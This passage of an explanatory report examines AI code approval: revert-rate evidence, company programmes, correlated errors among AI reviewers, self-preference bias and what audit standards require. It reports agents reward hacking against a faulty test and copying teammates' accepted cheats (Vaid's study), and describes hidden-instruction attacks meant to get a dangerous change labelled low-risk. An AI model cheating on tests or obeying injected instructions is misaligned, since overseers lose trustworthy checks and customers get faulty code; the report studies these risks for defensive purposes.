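| Agents | 891 | 39 | 4.9 | 0.5% |
| People | 23 | 47 | 3.8 | 5.4% |

In this example, agents and people are equally good at each kind of work, yet their revert rates differ tenfold. Intercom's actual gap may have other causes too, including better code from agents. To find out, Intercom would need to compare changes of similar size and difficulty in the same parts of its code. But in the open-source repositories that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues studied, agents' changes needed more fixes than people's.

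### Should an AI refuse large changes or risky ones?

Intercom's agent won't approve large pull requests and asks engineers to break them up. But North (2026), of the backup company Rewind, argues in *Review is the bottleneck now* that size is a poor guide to risk. Twelve lines that add an index to a database table with 50 million rows can lock the table and take production down, while 3,000 lines of automatically regenerated code may be harmless. The rounding change supports this argument, because a few lines altered every invoice.

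Rewind has more than a dozen AI reviewers, each looking for one kind of problem. An ordinary program with fixed rules uses their findings to decide whether the AI may approve the change. Engineers can test those rules and explain why a change got through, though the findings still depend on a model's judgment. People also went through each repository and listed the paths that always need human review.

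Rewind requires a person to merge any change an agent wrote, even when Rewind's AI has approved it. This attaches a person's name to each release, but Hanna could merge a change unread as easily as she could approve one unread.

When North reported the results, Rewind had used the system for two weeks, and its verdicts did not affect merging during the first week. The AI judged about 40% of pull requests safe to approve, though North warns that one-line updates to internal libraries inflated that figure. Rewind traced no reverts or incidents to the AI's approvals. When people also reviewed changes the AI had approved, they agreed with it about 99% of the time. This is limited evidence that the approvals were sound, because reviewers could see the AI's verdicts on the pull requests, and a reviewer who approves nearly everything will nearly always agree with an AI's approvals.

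Customer.io, which makes marketing software, considers both the size and the risk of a change. *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, by Bates, describes a system that first judges how complex a change is, then raises that rating if the change touches a sensitive area such as permissions. It considers reassuring evidence, such as tests or a rollback plan, only after that. The order matters because good tests make a complex change safer without making it simple. The AI approves over 60% of pull requests, and Bates reports no production incidents from more than 500 approvals in three months. Most faulty changes don't cause a production incident, so the approved changes could still include many faults.

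Anthropic's Claude Code team uses a model to decide whether a change needs zero, one or two human approvals, though changes to some paths always need a person's approval. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) reports that merged changes more than doubled between June and September, while the share reverted fell by more than 40%. If merged changes had exactly doubled and the share reverted had fallen by exactly 40%, total reverts would have risen by 20%. The figures cover the whole release process, including automated tests, AI reviews and a period of internal use before public release, so they don't isolate the approval rule's effect.

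### Who checks the AI's approvals and the rules behind them?

Anyone who can edit the risk rules can decide which changes skip review. Mirage Security reportedly treats changes to its risk rules as high-risk, so they need human review. Rewind's rules likewise require a person for any change that affects who can approve future changes. Claude Approvals reads its policy from the main branch, so a pull request can't loosen the rules that apply to it, but a team still has to control who can merge a new policy.

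Each week, a person at Mirage reportedly also reviews every merge the AI approved. This limits how long a bad change goes unread and can reveal faults that nobody has complained about, but it can't stop the change from reaching customers. It also uses some of the time that automatic approval saves. If an AI approved 100 of the billing team's 200 weekly changes, reading those 100 for six minutes each would take 10 hours, almost half of the team's 20.8 hours of review time. A busy team might have to read a random sample instead.

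Vercel also has to guard against people who try to fool the model, so it removes invisible characters that could hide instructions and never automatically approves changes from first-time contributors. The model has no tools and can choose only between the two labels. Phamous and colleagues conclude that a successful attack would, at worst, get one low-risk change approved. That understates the danger, because an attacker would try to get a dangerous change labeled LOW. The fixed rules would stop this only if the change touched 100 files or a file with a code owner.

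### Have any of these programmes failed?

Vercel, Rewind and Customer.io report no incidents from changes that their AI approved, and Intercom reports no reverts in its pilot. Public accounts of a company abandoning AI approval are hard to find. The nearest case involved AI review, when GitHub began in July 2026 to add Copilot as an automatic reviewer for teams that turned on Code Quality, a separate product. Users objected that adding a reviewer should be their choice, and GitHub (2026) reversed the default in August. We can learn little from the reversal about whether AI approval is safe, because users were objecting to the lack of choice.

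The lack of reported failures is weak evidence of safety. Companies may be more willing to write about a trial that went well than one they stopped after a bad release. Several of these companies also sell AI products. GitHub and Anthropic sell AI approval, Vercel runs its system through an AI service that it sells, and Intercom sells an AI customer-service agent. Their figures may be accurate, but the companies chose what to measure and publish.

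One developer's records are less encouraging. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, paddo (2026) counted 51 times that a second model reviewed a change Claude had already passed. It found a serious bug in 29 of them. This is a small sample from one person, and it may include an unusual number of difficult changes. Still, it shows that an AI can approve changes with serious bugs, though not whether a second model would catch them reliably.

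### What does a revert rate miss?

A faulty change raises the revert rate only if someone notices the fault, traces it to that change and decides to undo the change. Hanna's team might never revert the rounding change. Once a customer complained about the missing cent, the team would probably fix the refund code in a new pull request and keep the new rounding rule, which finance had asked for. The original change would then count as a success in all of these revert rates, even though it caused a fault.

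Security flaws can go unnoticed for longer. If a change removes a permission check, the software keeps working for honest customers, so nobody has a reason to revert it until an attacker finds the gap. Bates describes one flaw that Customer.io's AI caught. A developer wanted to send figures on users' activity to an outside service, but the data also contained the users' names and email addresses, which the service would have stored. The tests passed, and the code would have run without visible error.

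**Slow damage** is also hard to see in a revert rate, and two weeks of data, like Rewind's, can't capture it. An agent might copy the rounding code into a new feature instead of reusing it. Each copy works, but after a year the team may have to edit nine places for a new tax rule, and it could easily miss one. By then, other code depends on the copies, so the team can't simply revert the changes that added them.

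Companies can measure some of the problems that revert counts miss. Wang's team tracks incidents as well as reverts. A team could also count later fixes to each change, or plant faults to test whether its approver catches them. Vercel tested whether hidden instructions could fool its model, but such a test covers only the attacks someone thought to include.

Lost understanding is harder to measure. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the Claude Code team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of its codebase, which may be true of most large codebases. Skipping review of a spelling correction loses almost no understanding. But if nobody on the team understood the billing code, the revert rate could even fall, because engineers who don't know how the code should behave are less likely to notice when it goes wrong.

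## Are two AI systems two independent checks?

Some companies now let one AI approve code that another AI wrote. *The End of Code Review* recommends this as long as the reviewing agent is independent. But if Hanna's agent forgets the refunds and the reviewing agent forgets them for the same reason, the review won't catch the omission.

Two checks have independent errors if knowing that one missed a defect tells you nothing about whether the other missed it. Suppose each check misses a share p of all defects. The share that both miss is

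p² + r·p(1 − p)

where r is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they miss exactly the same defects. If each check misses 20% of defects and r = 0, both miss 0.2², or 4%. If r = 0.5, both miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12, or 12%, which is three times as many.

Two checks can make correlated errors even if neither influences the other. Suppose half of all defects are easy and both checks catch all of them, while each check independently misses 40% of the hard ones. Each then misses 20% of all defects. Both miss 16% of the hard defects, or 8% of the total, so the correlation between their errors is r = 0.25.

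### People make the same mistakes too

In the late 1970s, Chen and Avizienis proposed N-version programming, which means running several versions of a program and taking the majority's answer. Its predicted reliability depended on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

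Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared their outputs with those of a trusted reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, and the researchers rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, more than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees,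 as well as when it is 0.

The experiment used one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. Their result also applies to ordinary review. Hanna and her colleague aren't fully independent either, because a connection that one engineer overlooks is often easy for another to miss.

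### Do different models make the same mistakes?

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the first 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of the million further tests, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Many of the programs calculated the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

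The excess over the prediction was larger for the students, at about tenfold, than for the agents, at about fourfold. But that ratio depends on how many programs fail and how often, so it helps to compare individual pairs. Among pairs of faulty programs from different agent systems, 87 of 158 failed on exactly the same inputs, so r = 1. For the students, the published counts imply that r was at most about 0.59 for any pair from different universities. The faulty agent programs therefore failed more alike than the students' programs did. However, 27 of the 48 agent programs never failed, and most of the others got the same hard part of the specification wrong.

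Models also agree on wrong answers outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company. It was also higher between more accurate models, even after controlling for shared companies. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them.

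*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more agreement, with failing models choosing the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A company that uses several AI reviewers should therefore be wary of letting the majority overrule a lone objection. Letting any one reviewer block a change would catch more faults but raise more false alarms.

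### Do models go easier on their own code?

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) describes self-preference bias, a model's tendency to favour its own answers when judging them. A model is likely to mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated those less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company.

The effect also appears in code review, though not for every model. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten models review finished code without telling them who wrote it. Half of the code was wrong. Three GPT models accepted 68–82% of their own wrong code but 37–52% of other models'. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own and 75% of the others'. Two more models showed smaller differences, and four showed no clear difference.

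Part of this may come from how Cuadron and Gupta chose the code. The wrong examples were work each model had already submitted as finished, so the model had already missed those faults once. But the GPT models also rejected less of their own correct code, which suggests they tend to accept code that solves a problem their way.

Besides showing self-preference, the reviewing models gave the right verdict only 53% of the time overall. The seven most lenient accepted 77–95% of all the wrong code, while the three strictest rejected 41–58% of the correct code.

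Some apparent self-preference has another explanation. In *TensorBench* (2026), two model judges agreed about 16 percentage points more often on runs by a GPT-5.5 agent than on other agents' runs. Nearly all of the GPT-5.5 agent's runs were clean, so the judges would have agreed on most of them even if GPT-5.5 did not favour its own family.

### Does a different vendor, prompt or context help?

Two AI checks are somewhat more independent if they use different models. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, collected solutions to 224 programming problems from twelve models. Majority votes among three solutions from a mix of models achieved 44% of the benefit they would have had if errors were independent, compared with 27% when all three solutions came from one model. Mixing prompting styles instead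 made little difference.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested review directly, planting 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by a Claude model, which included code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Reviewing in a fresh session, without the conversation that produced the work, was not significantly better than reviewing in the same session. Adding a reviewer from another vendor looked more useful. One Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two Claude reviews. The counts for the mixed pair imply an r of about 0.31.

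Two GPT-5.4 reviews found nearly as many errors as the mixed pair, so some of the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. For code alone, a fresh Claude session scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4. Song also couldn't check the Claude records against the model's original output, so these results are tentative.

The reviewer's ability can matter more than its vendor. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, gave 116 programming problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and to Codex with GPT-5.5, then had each model review both sets of answers. The reviewer could not run the code and had to return a final version.

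| Author | No review | Codex reviews | Claude reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex | 71.6% correct | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Claude | 91.4% correct | 82.8% | 91.4% |

Having Codex, another vendor's system, review Claude's answers made them worse, because Codex replaced some correct programs with faulty ones. Claude improved Codex's answers, but this may be partly because it solved the problems again itself. An approver that can only accept or reject a change couldn't do that.

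None of these changes removes mistakes that come from a shared request, such as Hanna's one-line prompt, which doesn't mention refunds. Giving the reviewer the finance ticket and the rest of the billing code may reduce the overlap more than changing the model.

### How much can a correlated reviewer still add?

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an author and reviewer from the same model family are not independent, and that two correlated checks miss about as much as one. The first point is sound, but the second holds only if r is close to 1. With p = 0.2 and r = 0.5, a second check still catches 40% of what the first one missed. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, taking the majority answer of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, despite the strong correlation. In the table above, Codex also improved its own answers by 13 percentage points.

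A comparison between human and AI pairs therefore needs both numbers, how much each reviewer misses and how much their misses overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three vendors' models, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Forecasting is very different from code review, but the figures can illustrate the trade-off:

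| Pair | Each misses | r | Both miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two AI reviewers | 20% | 0.77 | 16% |
| Two people, equally good | 20% | 0.2 | 7% |
| Two people, less careful | 40% | 0.2 | 21% |

Two people do better than two models if they read as well as the models do, and worse if they skim. A person paired with a model may do better than either pair, since the model can search every file for code that rounds, and Hanna's colleague may remember the last complaint about a refund. That is a plausible guess, but these studies didn't measure how often a person and a model miss the same defects in a change.

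### What if the reviewer can see earlier approvals?

Agents can also pick up errors from each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems that each had one wrong test. Correct code failed that test, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. An agent could follow the rule by submitting correct code or by reporting the faulty test.

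When agents running one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then gave agents a shared record of their teammates' work, with an automatic label showing whether each submission had been accepted. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The effect also appeared in the other OpenAI models tested, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

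Rejecting a cheat did not always prevent further cheating. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated.

Vaid tested agents that write code, not reviewers that see earlier approvals, so the result may not apply to review. But a reviewer could plausibly treat a past approval as permission in the same way. Song describes an earlier pilot in which later AI reviewers could see previous conclusions and simply confirmed them. If that happens, one wrong approval can lead to more, and adding reviewers that read the same history gives little protection.

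A company can reduce this risk by having each reviewer reach a verdict before seeing anyone else's. It can also give reviewers the written rules instead of a collection of past approvals. Reviewers will still see the merged code, which the company evidently accepted. When the team finds a bad approval, it should correct the code, not just add a note. In Vaid's study, a note saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

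### Independent errors and independent interests

Even two reviewers with r = 0 might not protect the company from Hanna. Preventing fraud also requires independence of interest, meaning that the people who control each check don't gain from the same wrongdoing. If Hanna tries to send stray cents to her own account, her colleague would get none of the money and could lose his job for approving the transfer. Two copies of a model wouldn't gain from the theft either, but they have no jobs to lose, and Hanna may be able to configure both. She could tell one agent to add the transfer and tell the other that such transfers are normal.

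Using two vendors wouldn't prevent this. Knight and Leveson noticed a similar problem in an earlier experiment, in which programmers worked from specifications in three different languages. One person had written all three specifications, so they called the specifications' independence "syntactic only".

*Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a system should be able to show that the reviewing model received all the material and came from another provider. That is useful evidence about errors, but a company also needs to know who wrote the reviewer's instructions.

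| Author and reviewer | Are their errors independent? | Are the interests behind them independent? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hanna and her colleague | Partly | Yes, unless they collude |
| Two copies of one model, both configured by Hanna | Least | No |
| Two vendors' models, both configured by Hanna | Partly | No |
| Two vendors' models, the reviewer configured by another team | Partly | Largely, if Hanna can't influence the reviewer |

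In the last arrangement, the other team should control the reviewer's model, its prompt and what it can read. Hanna would then need that team's help to weaken the check. This still does not meet the two-party rule, because nobody on the other team has agreed to her particular change.

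## What do auditors and standards require?

A company can choose whether to follow SLSA's two-party rule. It has less choice about the texts that auditors use, because customers, card companies or the law may insist on them. Six are especially relevant to a change like the new rounding rule:

- SOC 2 is an auditor's report on a service company's controls, which business customers often request before they buy. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria.
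- Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes the management of public companies in the United States assess their controls over financial reporting every year. At larger companies, the outside auditor also gives an opinion on them.
- The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, applies to companies that handle payment-card data.
- NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, usually known as SP 800-53, is the US standards agency's catalogue of controls for federal systems.
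- ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and companies can obtain a certificate for meeting it.
- The European Union has technical standards for banks, insurers and other financial firms under its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025.

The provisions on changes in these texts don't mention AI agents. Whether an agent can satisfy a provision depends largely on whether the provision requires a person or only a function, such as approval.

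### Criteria and controls

The SOC 2 criterion on change management, CC8.1, requires a company to authorise, document, test and approve its changes, among other steps (quoted in Kirkpatrick, *SOC 2 Academy*, 2019). The AICPA also publishes "points of focus" for each criterion. One of them, reproduced in Cloudaware's *CC8.1-8 Approves System Changes*, calls for a process to approve changes before implementation but does not specify who or what approves them. The accounting firm AAFCPAs (2023) describes points of focus as considerations and not criteria, so even this one is optional to a degree.

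Colby (2023) notes in *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports* that the SOC 2 criteria don't define a company's controls. Each company writes its own, and the auditor tests whether the company followed them.

Suppose a company has the written control "A second engineer approves every change before release," but lets Copilot approve changes to tests and documentation. The company may still meet CC8.1, because it has a process for approving changes. But it has broken its own control, because Copilot isn't an engineer.

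The auditor's chance of noticing depends on how often this happened. If Copilot approved 2% of the year's changes and the auditor samples 25 at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.98^25 ≈ 0.40

or 40%. If Copilot approved 20%, the chance is over 99%. The auditor would list what they found as an exception, and customers who read the report would see it even if the auditor decided that other controls were enough to meet the criterion.

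The company should therefore rewrite the control before it changes the practice. A new version might be, "A person other than the requester approves every high-risk change. An automated reviewer may approve low-risk changes under rules that the security team maintains." If the switch happens partway through the audit period, the auditor has to test the old wording up to that date and the new wording after it.

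Compliance software may need changing too. In *AI-Only Code Reviews and SOC 2 Change Management*, a post on the user forum of the compliance-software company Vanta, RK asks how to stop Vanta's pull request approval test from flagging every automated merge as a failure. RK also asks whether anyone has passed a SOC 2 audit when some changes had no human approver.

An organization's own policy can also be stricter than the standard behind it. Stanford University's *Custom Application Code Change Reviews Policy*, written to comply with PCI DSS, requires individuals other than the author to review code changes. Version 4.0.1 of PCI DSS sets that condition only for manual reviews. If Stanford relied on an AI reviewer alone, it could satisfy the standard's rule on code review and still break its own policy.

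### What each text requires

| Provision | Duty | Person or function? | Agent as proposer | Agent as approver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SOC 2, CC8.1 | Authorise, document, test and approve changes | Function | Fits | Fits if the company's control allows it |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 404 | Assess controls over financial reporting | Management makes the assessment | Fits | Possible, but hard to test |
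| PCI DSS 6.2.3 | Review custom code for vulnerabilities before release | Individuals only if the review is manual | Fits | Fits as an automated reviewer |
| PCI DSS 6.5.1 | Document approval by "authorized parties" | Unclear, but the guidance refers to individuals | Fits | Doubtful |
| SP 800-53, AC-5 | Separate the duties that the organisation identifies | Individuals | Fits | Can't replace one of the separated individuals |
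| SP 800-53, CM-3 | Review, approve or reject, and record changes | Function, often a board | Fits | Possible under that body's oversight |
| SP 800-53, CM-5 | Restrict access for making changes | Individuals, in the discussion | Doubtful if it acts directly on production | Not addressed |
| SP 800-53, CM-5(4) | Require two authorisations for selected changes | Two individuals | Fits | Doesn't fit |
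| ISO 27001, control 8.32 | Put changes through change management procedures | Function | Fits | Fits if the procedures allow it |
| EU rules, Article 17 | Keep approval independent of requesting and implementing | Functions | Fits | Possible if an independent function controls it |

ISO 27001 works much like SOC 2. A company selects controls according to its risks and must justify leaving out any that the standard lists. Another listed control, 5.3, requires the company to separate conflicting duties, so a procedure that let Hanna approve her own agent's work would be hard to defend. In SOC 2, a separate criterion, CC6.3, makes companies consider separation of duties when they grant access.

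### When PCI DSS needs a second person

PCI DSS is the most detailed of the six on code review. Requirement 6.2.3 covers custom software on systems that handle card data or connect to systems that do, and the review can be manual, automated or both. If the company reviews code manually, requirement 6.2.3.1 adds that "individuals other than the originating code author" must review the change and management must approve it. The manager can be anyone formally accountable for releases who is neither the author nor the reviewer, so a manual review of an engineer's code involves three people.

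Suppose Hanna's billing service handles card payments. If the agent counts as the author of the rounding change, Hanna could review it and a manager could approve it, so the change needs two people. If Hanna counts as the author because she requested the change, her colleague has to review it and the manager approve it, so it needs three. PCI Security Standards Council guidance gives reasons for both readings. One purpose of the review is to catch mistakes, and if Hanna didn't help write the code, she can look at it afresh. But the standard also aims to make fraud harder, and for that purpose the company should treat her as the author.

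A company that uses only automated review avoids this question. *Code Reviews*, which the payment-security firm SecurityMetrics updated in November 2026, could mislead readers on this point because it describes the requirement as review by someone other than the author, whether manual or automatic, and cites an older requirement number.

Automated review still has to look for vulnerabilities and lead to corrections before release, so a model that only sorts changes by risk, like Vercel's classifier, wouldn't be enough. Requirement 6.5.1 also calls for documented approval of each production change, separately from code review. The guidance recommends approval by individuals with the authority and knowledge to understand the change's impact. Guidance is weaker than a requirement, but a company whose only approver was a bot would have to explain to its assessor why it hadn't followed the guidance.

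PCI DSS requirement 6.5.4 covers separation of duties, keeping production roles apart from development and testing roles. According to the guidance, two people would then have to collude to hide an activity. If a company has too few staff for this, one person may hold several roles under PCI DSS as long as extra procedures provide accountability. The standard's example is a developer with a separate account for each role.

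The same guidance describes code review as tiring and recommends monitoring reviewers' workload. An assessor could reasonably ask a team that spends six minutes on each change how it follows that advice.

### Individuals in the NIST catalogue

Many controls in SP 800-53 leave a blank for the organisation to fill in. AC-5, for example, requires the organisation to identify the "duties of individuals requiring separation" and then set access rights to match. If Hanna's company lists requesting and approving billing changes as duties to separate, using an agent shouldn't let her do both.

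Control CM-5 in NIST SP 800-53 requires organisations to restrict access for making changes to systems. Its discussion says that organisations let only "qualified and authorized individuals" access systems to initiate changes. An agent that opens a pull request at an engineer's request can fit this, because the engineer initiates the change, but an agent that decides by itself to alter a production server is hard to reconcile with that wording, because no individual initiated the change.

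NIST's control on least privilege, AC-6, covers users and also a category that suits agents better, "processes acting on behalf of users". An optional addition, AC-6(8), prevents chosen software from running with more privileges than the person who runs it. According to the discussion of AC-6(8), a user can otherwise indirectly gain privileges that nobody assigned to them. Hanna would gain such privileges if her agent's account could change files that she can't.

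The strictest rule, CM-5(4), requires two qualified individuals to approve and implement selected changes. They must have the skill to judge whether the change is correct, and they are accountable for it, so no agent qualifies. FedRAMP, the US programme that authorises cloud services for federal use, has three baselines, which are the standard sets of controls that cloud suppliers have to meet. However, its *Configuration Management (CM)* doesn't include CM-5(4) in any of them, though it includes CM-5 itself in all three.

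### Independence under the EU's financial rules

Article 17 of the EU's technical standards requires mechanisms to ensure the "independence of the functions that approve changes" from those that request and implement them. It doesn't require requesting and implementing to be independent of each other, so an agent can write the change that Hanna requests. The article refers to functions, not people, so an AI might be able to approve the change if a team other than Hanna's controlled the AI's rules and instructions.

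Ordinary peer review may also fall short, because Article 17 doesn't specify whether two engineers on the same team, like Hanna and her colleague, can belong to different functions. A financial firm should probably define the approving role in writing and exclude anyone who requested or implemented the change.

Article 20 requires firms to uniquely identify the people and systems that access their information. Article 21 requires them to limit shared accounts as far as possible and to be able to identify who did what. Giving each agent its own account is consistent with these rules, but letting several engineers use one `billing-bot` password is much harder to justify. Article 17 requires a procedure for assessing and approving emergency changes after they are made, so a firm could let an agent make an urgent repair under adequate safeguards and have someone approve it later.

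### Is Vercel right about peer review?

Phamous and colleagues, including Vercel's head of governance, risk and compliance, Kacee Taylor, argue that compliance frameworks require a well-defined programme for managing changes, but not manual peer review specifically. This is true of SOC 2's CC8.1, ISO 27001's control 8.32, NIST SP 800-53's CM-3 and section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which doesn't mention code.

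For PCI DSS, the claim holds for code review if the review is automated. It is weaker for the separate approval under requirement 6.5.1, which, according to the guidance, individuals should give. It fails for CM-5(4), because an organisation that adopts that control needs two people.

The claim has a different problem under the EU's rules. Article 17 doesn't require a colleague to read the code, but a well-defined process isn't enough to meet it. Hanna's team could write clear rules for its approving agent, apply them consistently and record every decision. That process would be easy to audit, but it wouldn't meet Article 17 because the people who request changes would control their approval. AC-5 could also rule it out, depending on which duties the organisation chose to separate.

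Vercel also says its records improved, because the classifier gives a reason for every risk label. These reasons help an auditor understand why a change skipped human review, but they don't show that anyone tested the change, which CC8.1 also requires. Vercel says it stayed compliant with SOC 2 throughout, but its account doesn't include an auditor's assessment of the new process.

### What audit firms and standard setters have said about agents

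Acciarri and Sullivan (July 2026), two specialists at the audit and consulting firm PwC, argue in *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* that companies built their controls on the assumption that humans act, systems enforce rules and auditors review logs.

One paper describes an unnamed technology company with separate agents for sales, accounting, payroll and purchasing. Each agent stayed within its permissions, and every access review passed. After nine months, an internal audit found 87 cases in which the company had paid more in commission than it earned on the deal. No single system showed a conflict, because the problem came from the agents' combined actions.

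The example concerns business transactions, but a release can have the same weakness. The ticket system, GitHub and the deployment tool might each record a properly authorised action while Hanna controls all three through agents. Acciarri and Sullivan recommend checking separation of duties across the whole chain and applying change management to the software that coordinates the agents. Their claim that agents break all three assumptions at once goes too far, at least for pull requests, because GitHub can still block an unapproved merge and an auditor can still read the record.

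Acciarri and Sullivan also ask whether internal auditors still test AI controls by walking through them at a single point in time. This matters under section 404 because the rounding rule affects reported revenue. Under AS 2201, the US audit regulator's standard for these audits, the auditor checks that a control works as designed and that the person performing it has the necessary authority and competence. For a fully automated control, the auditor can often rely on an earlier test if the program hasn't changed and the controls over changes to it still work.

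That approach suits a fixed rule, such as blocking any merge without an approval, much better than it suits an AI approver. The model may approve one change and reject a similar one, and the vendor may replace it during the year. An auditor would therefore probably want to examine a larger sample of decisions from across the whole period, and test again after each model change.

NIST issued a minor update to SP 800-53 in August 2025, but FedRAMP's copy of the updated catalogue still has essentially the same text for CM-3 and CM-5. Companies and their assessors therefore have to work out how language about individuals and boards applies to agents.

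### Evidence for the invoice change

A PCI DSS assessor picks recent changes to production systems and traces each one back to its documentation. Starting from production matters when agents make changes, because a list of pull requests leaves out anything an agent changed directly on a production server. The company needs a complete list of production changes, taken from logs that neither the agent nor its requester can edit.

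For the rounding change, the auditor would need to answer these questions:

| Question | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Why did the company make the change? | Ticket 2181, including who in finance asked for it |
| Who gave the agent the task? | Hanna's login, her prompt and the time |
| What could the agent do? | Its account, its permissions that day, the model version and its instruction files |
| What changed? | The final commit, compared with the previous code |
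| What did the company test? | Results from sample invoices and security scans of that commit |
| Who approved it? | The colleague's account, the time and the exact version he approved |
| What reached customers? | A deployment log that links the installed software to the commit |
| How could the company undo it? | Written instructions for restoring the old version |

If an AI approved the change, the auditor would also need the policy in force at the time, the material the model received, its verdict, and a list of everyone who could edit the model's instructions. The company has to save the verdict when the model gives it, since running the review again could produce a different one.

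These records usually sit in several systems. Acciarri and Sullivan recommend linking them with shared identifiers. Ticket number 2181 could serve as one if it appeared in the prompt, the pull request and the deployment log. Some tools already produce part of the evidence. For example, AWS describes a pipeline that exports scan results in a standard format for compliance audits and logs each human approver's identity and decision.

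The records also have to be kept until the audit. CM-3 lets the organisation decide how long to keep them, but a SOC 2 audit often covers a full year. If the agent's vendor deletes session logs after 90 days, the auditor may find the commit and the approval but not Hanna's prompt.

Past approvals show that people followed the rule, but not that the system would have stopped them from breaking it. The auditor could test this by having Hanna ask the agent for a harmless change in a test repository with the same settings, approve it herself and try to merge it. If GitHub blocks the merge, the company has good evidence that its permission settings enforce the rule.

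## Can a change advisory board govern changes made by agents?

Compliance managers need evidence that somebody authorised each change, and many get it from a process that includes a change advisory board. *Streamlining change approval*, from DORA, a software delivery research programme now part of Google Cloud, describes this use of boards. A board could keep approving changes this way when agents write them, but its approval is worth little if its members don't understand the changes or have no time to discuss them.

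### What the board does

Many boards follow ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on running IT services. In the glossary of ITIL (2011), the board's members usually come from all parts of the IT organisation, the business and outside suppliers. ITIL divides changes into three types:

- A standard change is low-risk, fairly common and follows a set procedure, such as resetting a password. The organisation authorises it in advance, so nobody has to ask each time.
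- A normal change needs its own assessment, which should be more thorough if the risk is higher.
- An emergency change can't wait, perhaps because it fixes a major outage. A subgroup of the board decides, and the organisation may pick its members when it calls the meeting.

A board doesn't have to see every normal change. According to Metro State University's guide *Change Enablement*, ITIL 4 encourages organisations to delegate authorisation, for example to peer reviewers or automated tests. ITIL (Version 5) initially left the ITIL 4 practice guides unchanged, but ITSM.tools' *ITIL (Version 5) Explained* lists AI use among the additions planned for the second half of 2026.

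### What the board needs from a proposer

WaTech (2023), Washington State's technology agency, expects a change request to include a test plan, a plan for undoing the change, and start and end dates. A board also relies on the person who brings the request. If Hanna brings the rounding change to a meeting, the members can ask her to explain it, get her to promise that it can be undone, and question her again next month if it goes badly.

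If an agent wrote the code, Hanna may struggle to answer what else depends on the old rounding, the question most likely to expose the refund fault. Someone could ask an agent during the meeting, and it might well find the refund code faster than Hanna could.

Agents are good at writing plans for undoing a change. Alstrom (2026), in *ITIL 5, AI, and the New Shape of Change Enablement*, describes a small team whose AI assistant prompts the team to consider risks and drafts a rollback checklist. This is useful, but a polished plan, like a polished pull request, is weak evidence of careful thought. Somebody with the access needed to carry out the plan also has to be on duty when the change goes live. And if a change to billing code produces wrong invoices, restoring the old code won't correct the ones customers have already received.

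Boards also learn whom to trust. The University of Houston's *IT Change Management Committee (CMC)* describes a board that meets weekly and a quarterly review of how well the people who request and make changes follow the rules. An agent's record is harder to interpret because the vendor may replace the model between meetings. But an agent might make a hundred similar changes in a quarter, and the board would learn more about that kind of change from them than it usually learns from one engineer's work.

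### Did boards make releases safer before agents?

In the best-known research on the subject, the book *Accelerate* (2018), Forsgren, Humble and Kim reported that approval by an external body, such as a change advisory board, was associated with slower delivery, less frequent deployment and slower recovery from failures, but had no correlation with the share of changes that failed. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes their conclusion that such approval is worse than having no approval process.

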